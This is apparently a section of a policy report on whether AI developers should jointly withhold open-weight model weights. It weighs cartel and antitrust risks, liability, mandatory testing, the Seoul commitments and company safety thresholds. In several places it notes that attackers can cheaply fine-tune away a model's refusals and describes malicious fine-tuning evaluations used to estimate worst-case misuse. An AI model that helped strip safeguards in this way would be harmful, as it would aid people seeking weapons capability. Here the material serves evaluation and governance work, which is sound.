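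Control over the threshold matters more. In October Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft safety bill for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) as a frontier model. He accepted that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected the bill to "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" eventually, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The bill was about safety duties, not withholding weights, but any fixed threshold meant for a few very large companies comes to cover ordinary developers as training gets cheaper.

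A threshold that moves with the leading closed models could be worse for competition. DeepSeek puts a model in its top tier when it reaches the level of those models. This is a cautious policy for one company, but if it became a rule for the whole industry, open-weight developers could publish freely only while they were behind, and closed developers would raise the limit whenever they improved their own products.

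The test can also favour closed models. Mike Masnick makes this complaint about Anthropic's wider position in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), whose full title adds that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". A careful test of open weights would require evaluators to remove the filters and fine-tune the model for harm. A model could fail that test even though the same model, kept closed with its filters in place, would pass. Supporters can fairly answer that the two releases carry different risks, but the developer that publishes its weights would still be at a disadvantage.

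### The July letter and the interests behind it

The open letter of 24 July combined these arguments. Kimi K3 had just appeared, and Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Microsoft and the other signatories said that open weights create competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and application developers as well as model developers, and that they let customers avoid depending on one provider and keep control of their data. The signatories warned that a few closed models would be "single points of failure" and asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

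The letter responded to possible government action and did not mention a private agreement. Most of its economic argument still applies to such an agreement, since a customer who cannot download a model is no better off when companies, rather than a government, made the decision.

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed, as Constantin noted that day in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Coverage soon focused on their absence, and OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. PPC Land put the number of signatories at 77 by the time Amodei replied on 27 July. Anthropic remained the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign.

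In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", but he disagreed with the letter's claims about safety. He also conceded that banning US businesses from using Chinese open models "would protect US AI companies from competition", though he said that had never been his goal.

Many people doubted Dario Amodei. Lowe Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. But the signatories who supported open models had interests too. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more developers use open models, and that it planned to spend $26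 billion on such models over five years. Meta can use free models to undercut rivals' subscriptions. Most startups backed by the signatory venture funds cannot afford to train large models of their own.

Signing does not reliably show what a company wants. OpenAI signed, yet Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes both companies warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said Chinese advances were not an argument against openness, but wanted a national framework for evaluating new models.

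The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill shows that a company's motives reveal little about the effects of what it proposes. Sacks thought the bill would burden too many companies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it too weak and thought Anthropic's business interests had won out over safety. Both could be right about the effects, because a bill can impose paperwork on many developers and still make it hard for the government to stop a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will change the draft. Motives are also a poor guide to agreements on withholding weights. A model that helps an amateur make a virus is just as dangerous if the company that wants it kept private also hopes to make money, and a sincere company can still propose a threshold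 that ruins its competitors.

### Leaving room for rivals

Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in an August post to the investor Gavin Baker, which The Code archived. He rejected the idea that the only choice is between concentrating AI in a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect weak people better than a mob does. He also thinks that AI concentrates power by its nature, because more computing produces better models, and that open weights only shift some of that power to whoever owns the most chips. Taboga's account partly supports him, since few customers have the chips and staff to turn weights into a working service. But withholding weights could still hurt customers, because even those who never download a model benefit when several hosts compete to serve it.

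Sacks replied that a regulator would become a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the US offices that license drivers), with models waiting in long queues for approval. Kahn sides with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco's restaurants face more rules than AI laboratories do and that, although large chains find it easier to comply, the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This is a good defence of safety testing, but it is less help to a withholding agreement, which would be more like restaurants with dining rooms agreeing that nobody may sell takeaways.

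Amodei's most specific reply is that Anthropic supports exemptions for small companies. He cites SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which he says exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Such an exemption can spare a startup the cost of compliance, but it would not work for an agreement to withhold weights, because a dangerous model does the same harm whoever publishes it. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June, so the same threshold would have exempted Kimi K3, one of the releases that an agreement most needed to cover.

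Setting the threshold high is more promising because GLM-5.2 and other cheap models could stay open, and most customers do not need the strongest model for most tasks. The letter's signatories recommend keeping frontier models for "genuine frontier problems". The effect on competition would depend on which capability the agreement limited. Hardly any customer pays for help with dangerous viruses, so a developer might remove that knowledge, publish the rest of the model and lose few sales. Hacking ability is harder to separate from programming ability, which is one of the main things customers buy. A limit on cyber capability could therefore keep open models out of a large and profitable market, even if it was meant only to prevent attacks.

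Outside judges would stop a laboratory from failing a rival's model to protect its own sales. Sacks does not trust the likely candidates and calls the evaluator METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Even a judge with no such ties would apply a test that someone else wrote. Singh proposes that companies instead ask the US Department of Justice to review a collaboration before it starts. Officials could ask whether the security reasons justify the restriction, limit the information that members exchange and decide how long any exclusivity should last. A safety evaluator would have no particular reason to ask about competition. Giving open-weight developers an equal say in the threshold would also help, because they would have to live with it.

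An expiry date limits the harm to customers, who would eventually get the weights, but it helps open developers less. Much of Kimi K3's appeal came from being close to the best closed models at release, and US companies responded with new products almost at once. A laboratory that had to wait a year would be publishing an outdated model. A wait no longer than the existing lag behind closed models would do open developers little harm, but it would also add little protection.

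## The case for company decisions or public law instead of an agreement

Some people who distrust a pact between competitors still want developers to keep dangerous models private. Sacks thinks companies that fear their own models should hold back without asking anyone to join them. In his July statement on open weights, Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models. Neither approach requires rivals to negotiate a threshold with each other, which removes much of the risk of a cartel.

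### Leaving it to each company

In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wanted them to stop asking for two things in return, an antitrust waiver and an approval process that would supersede product liability. He reasoned that the two companies are the frontier, so they need not wait for anyone else. In an interview summarized by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, he said that the two form a duopoly and that safety is a basic duty they should not trade for exemptions from antitrust or liability law.

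Sacks also wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". He probably meant that each company should stop on its own, since he accused them in the same post of wanting a cartel. If he meant it literally, he was recommending the sort of agreement that the consumers' lawsuit alleges. A company that acts alone runs much less legal risk. Stan reports that the lawsuit includes both Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

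But Sacks was writing about building powerful models, and he defends open weights. In July he said treating Chinese open models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he pointed to two US companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. His reasoning about the frontier also applies poorly to weights, because Anthropic and OpenAI could do everything he asks without changing what people can download. Other companies publish the strongest open-weight models.

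### What liability could do

Sacks expects product liability and market pressure to discipline companies. Europe is about to rely on liability more heavily. Constantin reports that from 9 December it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means that a producer can owe damages for a defect even if it took reasonable care. Erick Erickson, a columnist for The Patriot Post, adds that audits are a fixed cost which large companies absorb easily, while liability grows with what a product does. (He says that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the column.)

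The earlier example of two developers shows why liability might work without an agreement. Suppose the payoffs are the same, except that any developer who publishes expects to pay damages of *L*.

| | Payoff from withholding | Payoff from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| The rival withholds | 3 | 4 − *L* |
| The rival publishes | 0 | 1 − *L* |

Withholding is the better choice in both rows once *L* is above 1, so the developer does not need to trust its rival or know its plans. The penalty in the earlier example worked only if each developer was fairly confident that the other would withhold, because it applied only to a developer that published alone.

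However, *L* is an expected cost. If victims could trace the attack to the model and win in court in only one case in ten, damages would have to exceed 10 to have the same effect, which is more than three times what the developer gets when both withhold. A company that can't pay a large judgment also has less to fear from one. Liability therefore best supports acting alone where courts can reach the developer and connect the harm to its model.

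### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows that a company can restrict a model on its own. Anthropic limited the model to selected partners without waiting for a rival to promise the same, and it gave up sales to other customers in the meantime. The model also drew policymakers' attention. Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that Mythos had underscored both the risks and the opportunities of advanced AI in areas such as cybersecurity.

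Anthropic's decision shows that a leading company can restrict access before a law or pact requires it to. This supports Sacks's position, but it is weak evidence that developers would withhold weights they would otherwise publish. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so in practice it was choosing how many customers to serve, and it could expand access later and charge for it. A developer that competes by publishing its weights would have to give up the release entirely.

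Anthropic also had a lead, and this kind of restriction protects people only until someone else offers an equivalent model. By June the company was objecting to the US export-control order, arguing that rival models offered the same capability. If another developer had published weights as capable as Mythos while the partners were still repairing their software, attackers could have started using them that day.

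Moonshot and DeepSeek are more informative cases because they do publish weights. Moonshot curbed the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro but still released the model, so this was a decision about what to teach it. DeepSeek's written policy goes further because it covers withholding weights altogether, but it dates only from December and is too recent to show whether the company will withhold a leading model.

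The employees who signed the July letter on pacing doubted that companies would act alone. They wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". According to the Substack writer Amee Vanderpool, the consumers now cite those words in their lawsuit as evidence that coordination began months before September. A company with a clear lead can resist the pressure more easily.

### Testing required by law

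Anthropic's July statement separates two dangers. Amodei worries most about an authoritarian government building stronger models than the United States and using them for war or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this danger because the most dangerous model might be one a state trains in secret for its own army. He proposes countering this danger with tighter controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

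The other danger is that people will misuse powerful models or that the models will behave badly. Amodei accepts that open weights may carry more of this risk, but he rejects a ban on US businesses using Chinese open models because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He would rather test models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He also mentions joint research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open weights safer.

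Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described in June how such tests could work. He explains that Anthropic at first favoured laws that only required disclosure, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law might have missed them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and his model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees aircraft safety in the United States.

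A model trained with more than a set amount of computing would go to a qualified outside evaluator, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The evaluator would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block the model's release if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

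If the government blocked an open release, the developer would have to withhold the weights, just as under an agreement, but a public authority would make the decision and the developer could not withdraw. This partly answers Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators. He cites a complaint by the writer SE Gyges that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas an evaluator working under a statute would have the government's backing.

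The comparison with aircraft fails in one respect, because the FAA can ground a plane already in service but no agency can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, but for open weights it would have to rely almost entirely on the test before publication. Amodei asks for tests of both open and closed models but does not say whether evaluators should remove an open model's filters first.

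### Why obeying a statute is not a conspiracy

Public law also avoids an antitrust problem that a pact could raise. The cartel provision of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, applies to agreements between separate parties. If Congress required every developer to withhold models that fail a test, developers would be obeying the law and would not need promises from their competitors.

The US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). Landlords had argued that the city's rent ceilings conflicted with the Sherman Act. The Court held that the city had imposed the ceilings by itself, and that landlords did not enter into an agreement merely by complying. It distinguished the ceilings from laws that enforce terms private parties have chosen. An AI statute would therefore be safer from an antitrust challenge if Congress or an agency set the threshold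 than if the statute told developers to follow one they had agreed on among themselves.

This is different from what Amodei asked for in September, when he wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would be helpful for the US government to mediate, or at least enable, discussions between companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Someone can agree with them and still support a testing law, because the law would not need the exemption.

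### The limits of public law

Amodei acknowledges that legislation is slow. Congress can take several years to act, and in June he thought even governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, a hacking capability that first appears in a closed model could be available to download well before Congress passes a law about it.

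The politics in Washington are unfavourable as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that two days after the laboratory heads called for a slower pace, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, writes that he has largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, which puts him at odds with both Congress and the industry. But his remarks were about slowing down, and a testing law may have better prospects. Amodei said in July that the administration had moved towards testing, and the September accord on audits and internal controls is another sign of this shift, although it is voluntary.

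The government could use some existing powers without waiting for Congress. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. But if the agency acts only after a harmful release, its action would serve mainly as a warning to the next developer.

A law can also make the wrong rule hard to change. Amodei draws this lesson from Anthropic's own safety framework, where a rigid list of requirements for future models could easily lead staff to spend 95% of their compliance effort on things that hardly matter while missing some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its list far more easily than Congress can amend a statute. This is a good reason to let an agency update the tests, but doing so brings back the risk of regulatory capture. Erickson's example is the Civil Aeronautics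 Board, which approved no new major US airlines in 40 years. The board had economic powers over the airlines, whereas Amodei's plan would confine the regulator to four safety risks, making that kind of capture harder.

The most serious limit of national law on open weights is that it does not reach developers abroad. A US law could stop an American company from publishing a model and perhaps stop American websites from hosting a foreign one, but Moonshot could still publish its weights from Beijing. Amodei's objection to a ban applies here too, since an attacker would not care that the download was illegal in the United States. He says that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese government's participation. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them.

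### Where these positions part from the case for a pact

Whether a company's own decision is enough depends on how many developers can build a model above the threshold, and how far apart they are. While one company is well ahead, it can keep the capability from the public by itself, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos. Once several have similar models, each needs reason to believe the others will also withhold, unless publishing the weights would cost it more than it gained. Sacks thinks liability and customers already impose such a cost. Supporters of a pact doubt this, especially when the people harmed never bought the product.

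Supporters of a pact and supporters of public law disagree mainly about timing and reach. If Congress needs years to legislate and a dangerous open model is months away, an agreement could cover the gap. That would require companies to negotiate one faster than Congress could pass a law, which they have not yet shown they can do, and the lawsuit over pacing gives them a reason to be careful about talking at all.

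The greatest advantage of an agreement over a law is probably that it could include a company in Beijing and another in San Francisco without waiting for either country to legislate. This matters only if the Chinese developers would sign and their government would let them. If the Chinese government were willing to allow this, it might also be willing to require the tests itself, and then the companies would have less need of an agreement.

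## What the Seoul commitments require of open-weight releases

Companies in Beijing and San Francisco have signed the same safety promises once before. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen developers had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Moonshot and DeepSeek were not among the sixteen. The commitments are voluntary, but because several signatories publish weights, the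 commitments are the closest thing to a shared promise about open release.

### The clauses that bear on weights

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered clauses, of which the first four matter most for open-weight releases. Under clause I, each company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider how well the company's safeguards work against foreseeable use and misuse. For an open-weight model, foreseeable misuse surely includes fine-tuning away its refusals, since researchers have shown that this costs little.

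Clause II lets each company set its own thresholds. The company states the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose that point and gives examples. It should take input from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". A company can define its threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by how it will deploy the model, so two signatories may measure different kinds of things. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common and precise definition.

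Clause III covers safeguards, including "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". This duty to prevent theft ends when the company publishes the weights. A withholding agreement would need the same duty, because weights that a company keeps private can still leak if it stores them carelessly.

Clause IV contains the strongest promise. Companies will continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk below those thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

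Under clause V, companies should keep investing in their ability to meet the preceding commitments. Clause VI covers accountability, and the last two clauses cover openness. Clause VII lets a company keep information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government. But no clause entitles one signatory to see another's test results, which a developer would want to see before giving up a release because of a rival's promise.

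The opening paragraph also allows a signatory to change its approach, as long as it publishes an update with its reasons. A developer that raised its threshold to publish a model, and explained why, would probably still be honoring the commitments. Under a joint agreement, the other members would have to consent to the change.

### Whether publishing weights counts as deployment

The drafters did not define "deploy", so a company could argue that it only releases weights, and that whoever downloads and runs the model deploys it. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, an analysis of the terms for an open-weight model that Mistral released in April 2026, uses the word this way, calling the organisations that run the model its deployers. It points out that Mistral's bans on certain uses depend in practice on those organisations' own controls.

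The broader reading, which counts publishing weights as deployment, is much more convincing. The drafters wrote about "unreleased" weights, so they knew that companies release them. An assessment of foreseeable misuse would also be incomplete if it left out the form of release that is hardest to control. Two signatories even promoted their open models in the British announcement. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, said the institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, mentioned the company's latest open-source model, Llama 3. If publication were not deployment, the promise about deployment would not cover either signatory's main way of distributing models. Even on the narrow reading, the half of the promise that concerns development would still bind a publisher.

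Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, lists "open release" as a form of deployment, alongside internal use, limited release to vetted outsiders, and closed release in Meta's products. When Meta announced the new version, it said the same standards apply to all its frontier deployments, open or closed.

A larger gap is that the Seoul commitments cover only "frontier" models, defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so on a strict reading many of them fall outside the commitments, although a model six months behind can still be dangerous. Meta's framework largely closes this gap by covering any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and any model likely to be as advanced as an earlier one that Meta found could substantially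 contribute to a catastrophe. A joint agreement would need similar coverage, or a developer could publish a dangerous model on the grounds that another developer had a better one.

### What can count as a mitigation

If publishing weights is deployment, a signatory whose model crosses its threshold must reduce the risk or keep the weights private. The filters and monitoring that protect a hosted model are no help once an attacker has the weights. A licence that forbids weapons work still applies, but it will not deter someone already planning mass murder. A mitigation for open weights should therefore count only if it still works after an attacker alters the model.

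Meta accepts this in principle. When it tests a closed model's safeguards, it considers attackers who try to jailbreak the model through its interface. For an open release, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour by training it further. Meta says it will train a candidate for open release in the dangerous field to estimate the most the model could do there. It could therefore judge the same model acceptable to offer through an interface but too dangerous to release openly.

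Meta's example of an acceptable result in biology is harder to reconcile with open release. BioTIER tests whether a model refuses to provide information that could support biological weapons. For models above its lowest risk level, Meta would require a refusal or a safe answer at least 80% of the time in ordinary use, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60% of attempts under attack and still pass. If attempts were independent, someone who tried three times would get at least one unsafe answer about 94% of the time, since 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. A provider might notice the repeated attempts and close the account, but nobody monitors use of a downloaded model. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them where the deployment increases the risk, and an open release seems a clear case for doing so.

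In July 2026, Meta (2026) reported that it could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1, tested without safeguards, met the company's "high risk" threshold in both cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It released the model after judging that several layers of safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". The following month, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would publish the weights of a version of the next model, Muse Spark 1.2.

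That release came in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model received additional safety training because open weights raise their own concerns, and that it met the thresholds required for release. The announcement refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report later. It does not explain how the model became safe to publish when its predecessor might have been high-risk without safeguards. Perhaps the underlying ability was lower than Meta had feared, or the new training survived attempts to remove it. Meta may also have changed its threshold, since it assessed the model under a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. If the rating depended on refusals that a little fine-tuning could remove, the release would be hard to reconcile with clause IV.

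Meta kept Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, proprietary. Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Clause IV calls for this kind of decision, although a company might also keep its best model closed simply to sell access to it.

### Who published a framework

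The sixteen companies promised to publish their frameworks by the AI Action Summit in Paris, held in February 2025. OpenAI already had one, and Meta published its first version on 3 February, a week before the summit opened. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies. Ten were among the original sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Magic and Nvidia.

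That leaves six original signatories without a policy on METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, TII and Zhipu. Their absence is unfortunate for open weights because Mistral and Zhipu are two of the best-known publishers of weights outside the United States, and TII announced its commitments to open models and to safety in the same press release. These companies may have published frameworks since, but Mistral and Zhipu have continued to release models. Mistral released Medium 3.5 in April 2026, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 18 August. In October Mistral announced a stronger model, Mistral Large 4, whose weights were not yet available when Lambert (2026) wrote *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*.

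The Seoul text sets no penalty for missing the deadline. In the UK government's announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still define the thresholds themselves.

Some of the published policies lack elements that the commitments call for. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Of the original sixteen signatories, eight had published capability thresholds and nine had said when they would stop a deployment. Seven of the twelve policies included a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Of these elements, the testing plan matters most for open-weight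 releases, because a test that stops when the model refuses reveals little about what a determined user could do with the weights.

METR's survey compares what companies wrote but does not establish whether they followed it, and there is little evidence on that. To judge, an outsider would need the test results, the decision that followed and some way to check both, but clause VII allows a company to keep much of this from the public.

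Meta also changed its framework in April 2026, replacing "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical threshold and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at the high one. Under the previous version, which METR examined in December 2025, Meta would stop developing a model whose critical risk it could not mitigate. The change is a smaller retreat than the labels suggest, because Meta can release a high-risk model only if tested safeguards reduce its risk to the moderate level, which is close to what Seoul requires. More models should also cross a threshold now, since a model generally counts as high or critical risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas before it had to "uniquely enable" one. But what happens to those models depends more on Meta's opinion of its own safeguards, so the changes seem worse overall for open weights, where safeguards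 are weakest.

At Meta, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk make that judgment. They assign the risk level, and either can approve a model or ask for more tests. In August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised a further check, which the technology newsletter Sources describes as a new independent committee of Meta's board that will approve the criteria for releasing models and audit whether releases comply. The committee could stop an executive from bending the criteria to meet a launch date, but it belongs to Meta, and a competitor would have no say in what it approves.

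### One model under several frameworks

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model it has trained. The model refuses dangerous requests, but after an attacker fine-tunes it, it can guide someone with an undergraduate degree in biology through making and using a known biological agent, which that person could not have done with the tools of 2021. The agent could kill many people in one place but could not start a pandemic. The model gives experts no useful help with new agents. If the company hosted the model instead, filters would block nearly all dangerous requests.

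The table applies each company's biological threshold to this model. Meta's wording comes from its April 2026 framework. The other companies' wording comes from the versions METR quoted in December 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

| Company | Whom the model would have to help, and with what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon | Crosses the threshold |
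| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background, to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Crosses the "High" threshold |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled person, for example with a science education, to develop and deliver a known threat | Rates as "High" |
| Meta | People of low or moderate skill, to carry out the complex work behind a medium-impact weapon | Rates as "high" |
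| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources, adding to expected harm "at severe scale" | Depends on what counts as severe |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience, to develop a weapon | Falls short of the wording |
| Mistral and Zhipu | No policy on METR's list | No threshold to apply |

Crossing a threshold does not by itself forbid a release. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, and Meta's rule is similar. Either company could offer this model through an interface with filters, but would struggle to justify publishing the weights unless it first removed the biological knowledge and showed that fine-tuning did not bring it back. Anthropic and Microsoft would also have to strengthen their safeguards, and would face the same difficulty if they wanted to publish the weights.

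Google DeepMind might decide either way, because an agent that cannot start a pandemic may or may not cause harm on a severe scale. G42 could read its threshold literally and publish, since a biology graduate has more than introductory experience. Mistral or Zhipu could publish without contradicting any threshold on METR's list, although they would still have broken their promise to set one. If any of them published, everyone would have access to the model, including the attackers the first four companies had in mind.

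If the example is changed so that the model helps someone who has taken a single introductory biology course, the model now crosses G42's threshold. At Microsoft, its rating might rise from "High" to "Critical", which includes models that significantly lower the barriers for low-skilled attackers. At Anthropic, it would stay at the same level, because the next level concerns help to state weapons programmes. So the companies disagree about which facts matter as well as how much danger to accept.

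The Seoul commitments therefore amount to a shared procedure. Each signatory promises to choose a threshold, test against it and act on the result. Signatories could all keep this promise and still treat the same model weights differently. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher quoted in the British announcement, said at the outset that thresholds need to be "interoperable" so that safety extends beyond each company's own systems. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards. Almost two years later, *Beyond the Binary* still found "significant disparities in safety practices" for open weights across developers and countries.

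### What a common line would need

The companies would first need to agree on who the attacker is, what he is trying to make and how much harm it would do. This seems achievable for biology, since four of the companies in the table already assume roughly the same attacker. G42 would need to accept a slightly more skilled one, and Google DeepMind would need to say how many deaths count as severe.

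The companies would also have to agree on what to compare the model with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline. Meta uses two baselines. Its framework covers only disasters that people could not cause today without general-purpose AI. But it also describes uplift studies, experiments that measure how much a model helps people, and there the control group can use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. This second baseline rises with every release. Suppose 20% of volunteers complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task without AI, 40% do so with the open models already available, and 55% with the new one. The new model adds 35 percentage points compared with no AI, but 15 compared with existing open models. If the threshold were 20 points, the company could publish the model under the second comparison but not the first.

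Every member would also have to test a copy of the model whose safety training has been removed and which has been trained for the harmful task, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes this method, called malicious fine-tuning, and reports two experiments. For biology, the researchers gathered tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, while letting it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

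This is good evidence about gpt-oss, but part of the argument will not work for much longer. OpenAI could clear the model by showing that it was weaker than another model already known to be below the threshold. Once the leading closed models reach the threshold, being weaker than one of them no longer shows that a model is below it. Meta could not rule out high risk for Muse Spark 1.1, which suggests that at least some developers have reached that point. Those developers would have to measure a model's danger directly, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

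An agreement would also have to specify how much effort testers must make. A model that stays below the threshold after a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning might cross it after a few hundred thousand. Meta says it may take an attacker's costs into account, and a company that assumes attackers have little money will clear more models than one that assumes they have a lot.

Even an apparently exact score depends on such choices. As a first screen for hacking ability, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple exercises. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, it stays at the lowest risk level. Otherwise Meta treats it as high-risk until harder tests are complete. If the exercises were equally difficult and the attempts independent, a model with a success rate of *p* per attempt would solve a share of

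1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

This reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. A competitor that set the same 75% limit but allowed one attempt would let through a model almost six times as reliable, even though the two policies would look identical in a summary.

Test results also go out of date. Meta sensibly prepares a model for testing with the tools and supporting software that exist at the time, but those tools improve while published weights stay in circulation. A model just below the threshold in December could be above it by the following summer. A developer can retest a closed model and restrict it. For open weights, the threshold would have to include a margin for future improvements, and members with different expectations about progress would want different margins.

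Finally, someone other than the developer would need the authority to decide. OpenAI invited outside reviewers, including METR, to look at its work on gpt-oss. METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested whether malicious fine-tuning could take the model to the "High" threshold in biology and cybersecurity, but did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Such a review can expose a bad test, but it cannot stop a release. CFG, a European think tank, notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have thought their models safe too, but without a universal standard outsiders "can only take their word for it".

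## What the Frontier Model Forum, Partnership on AI and the 2026 accords require

Outside reviewers such as METR see what a developer chooses to show them, and they report to the public. A withholding agreement would also need rivals to tell each other what their models can do and act on that information. Several bodies and accords already bring rival developers together on safety. None sets a common limit on publishing weights, but some provide other parts that an agreement would need.

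### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. According to Just Security, the members do not include SpaceXAI or any startups or smaller companies.

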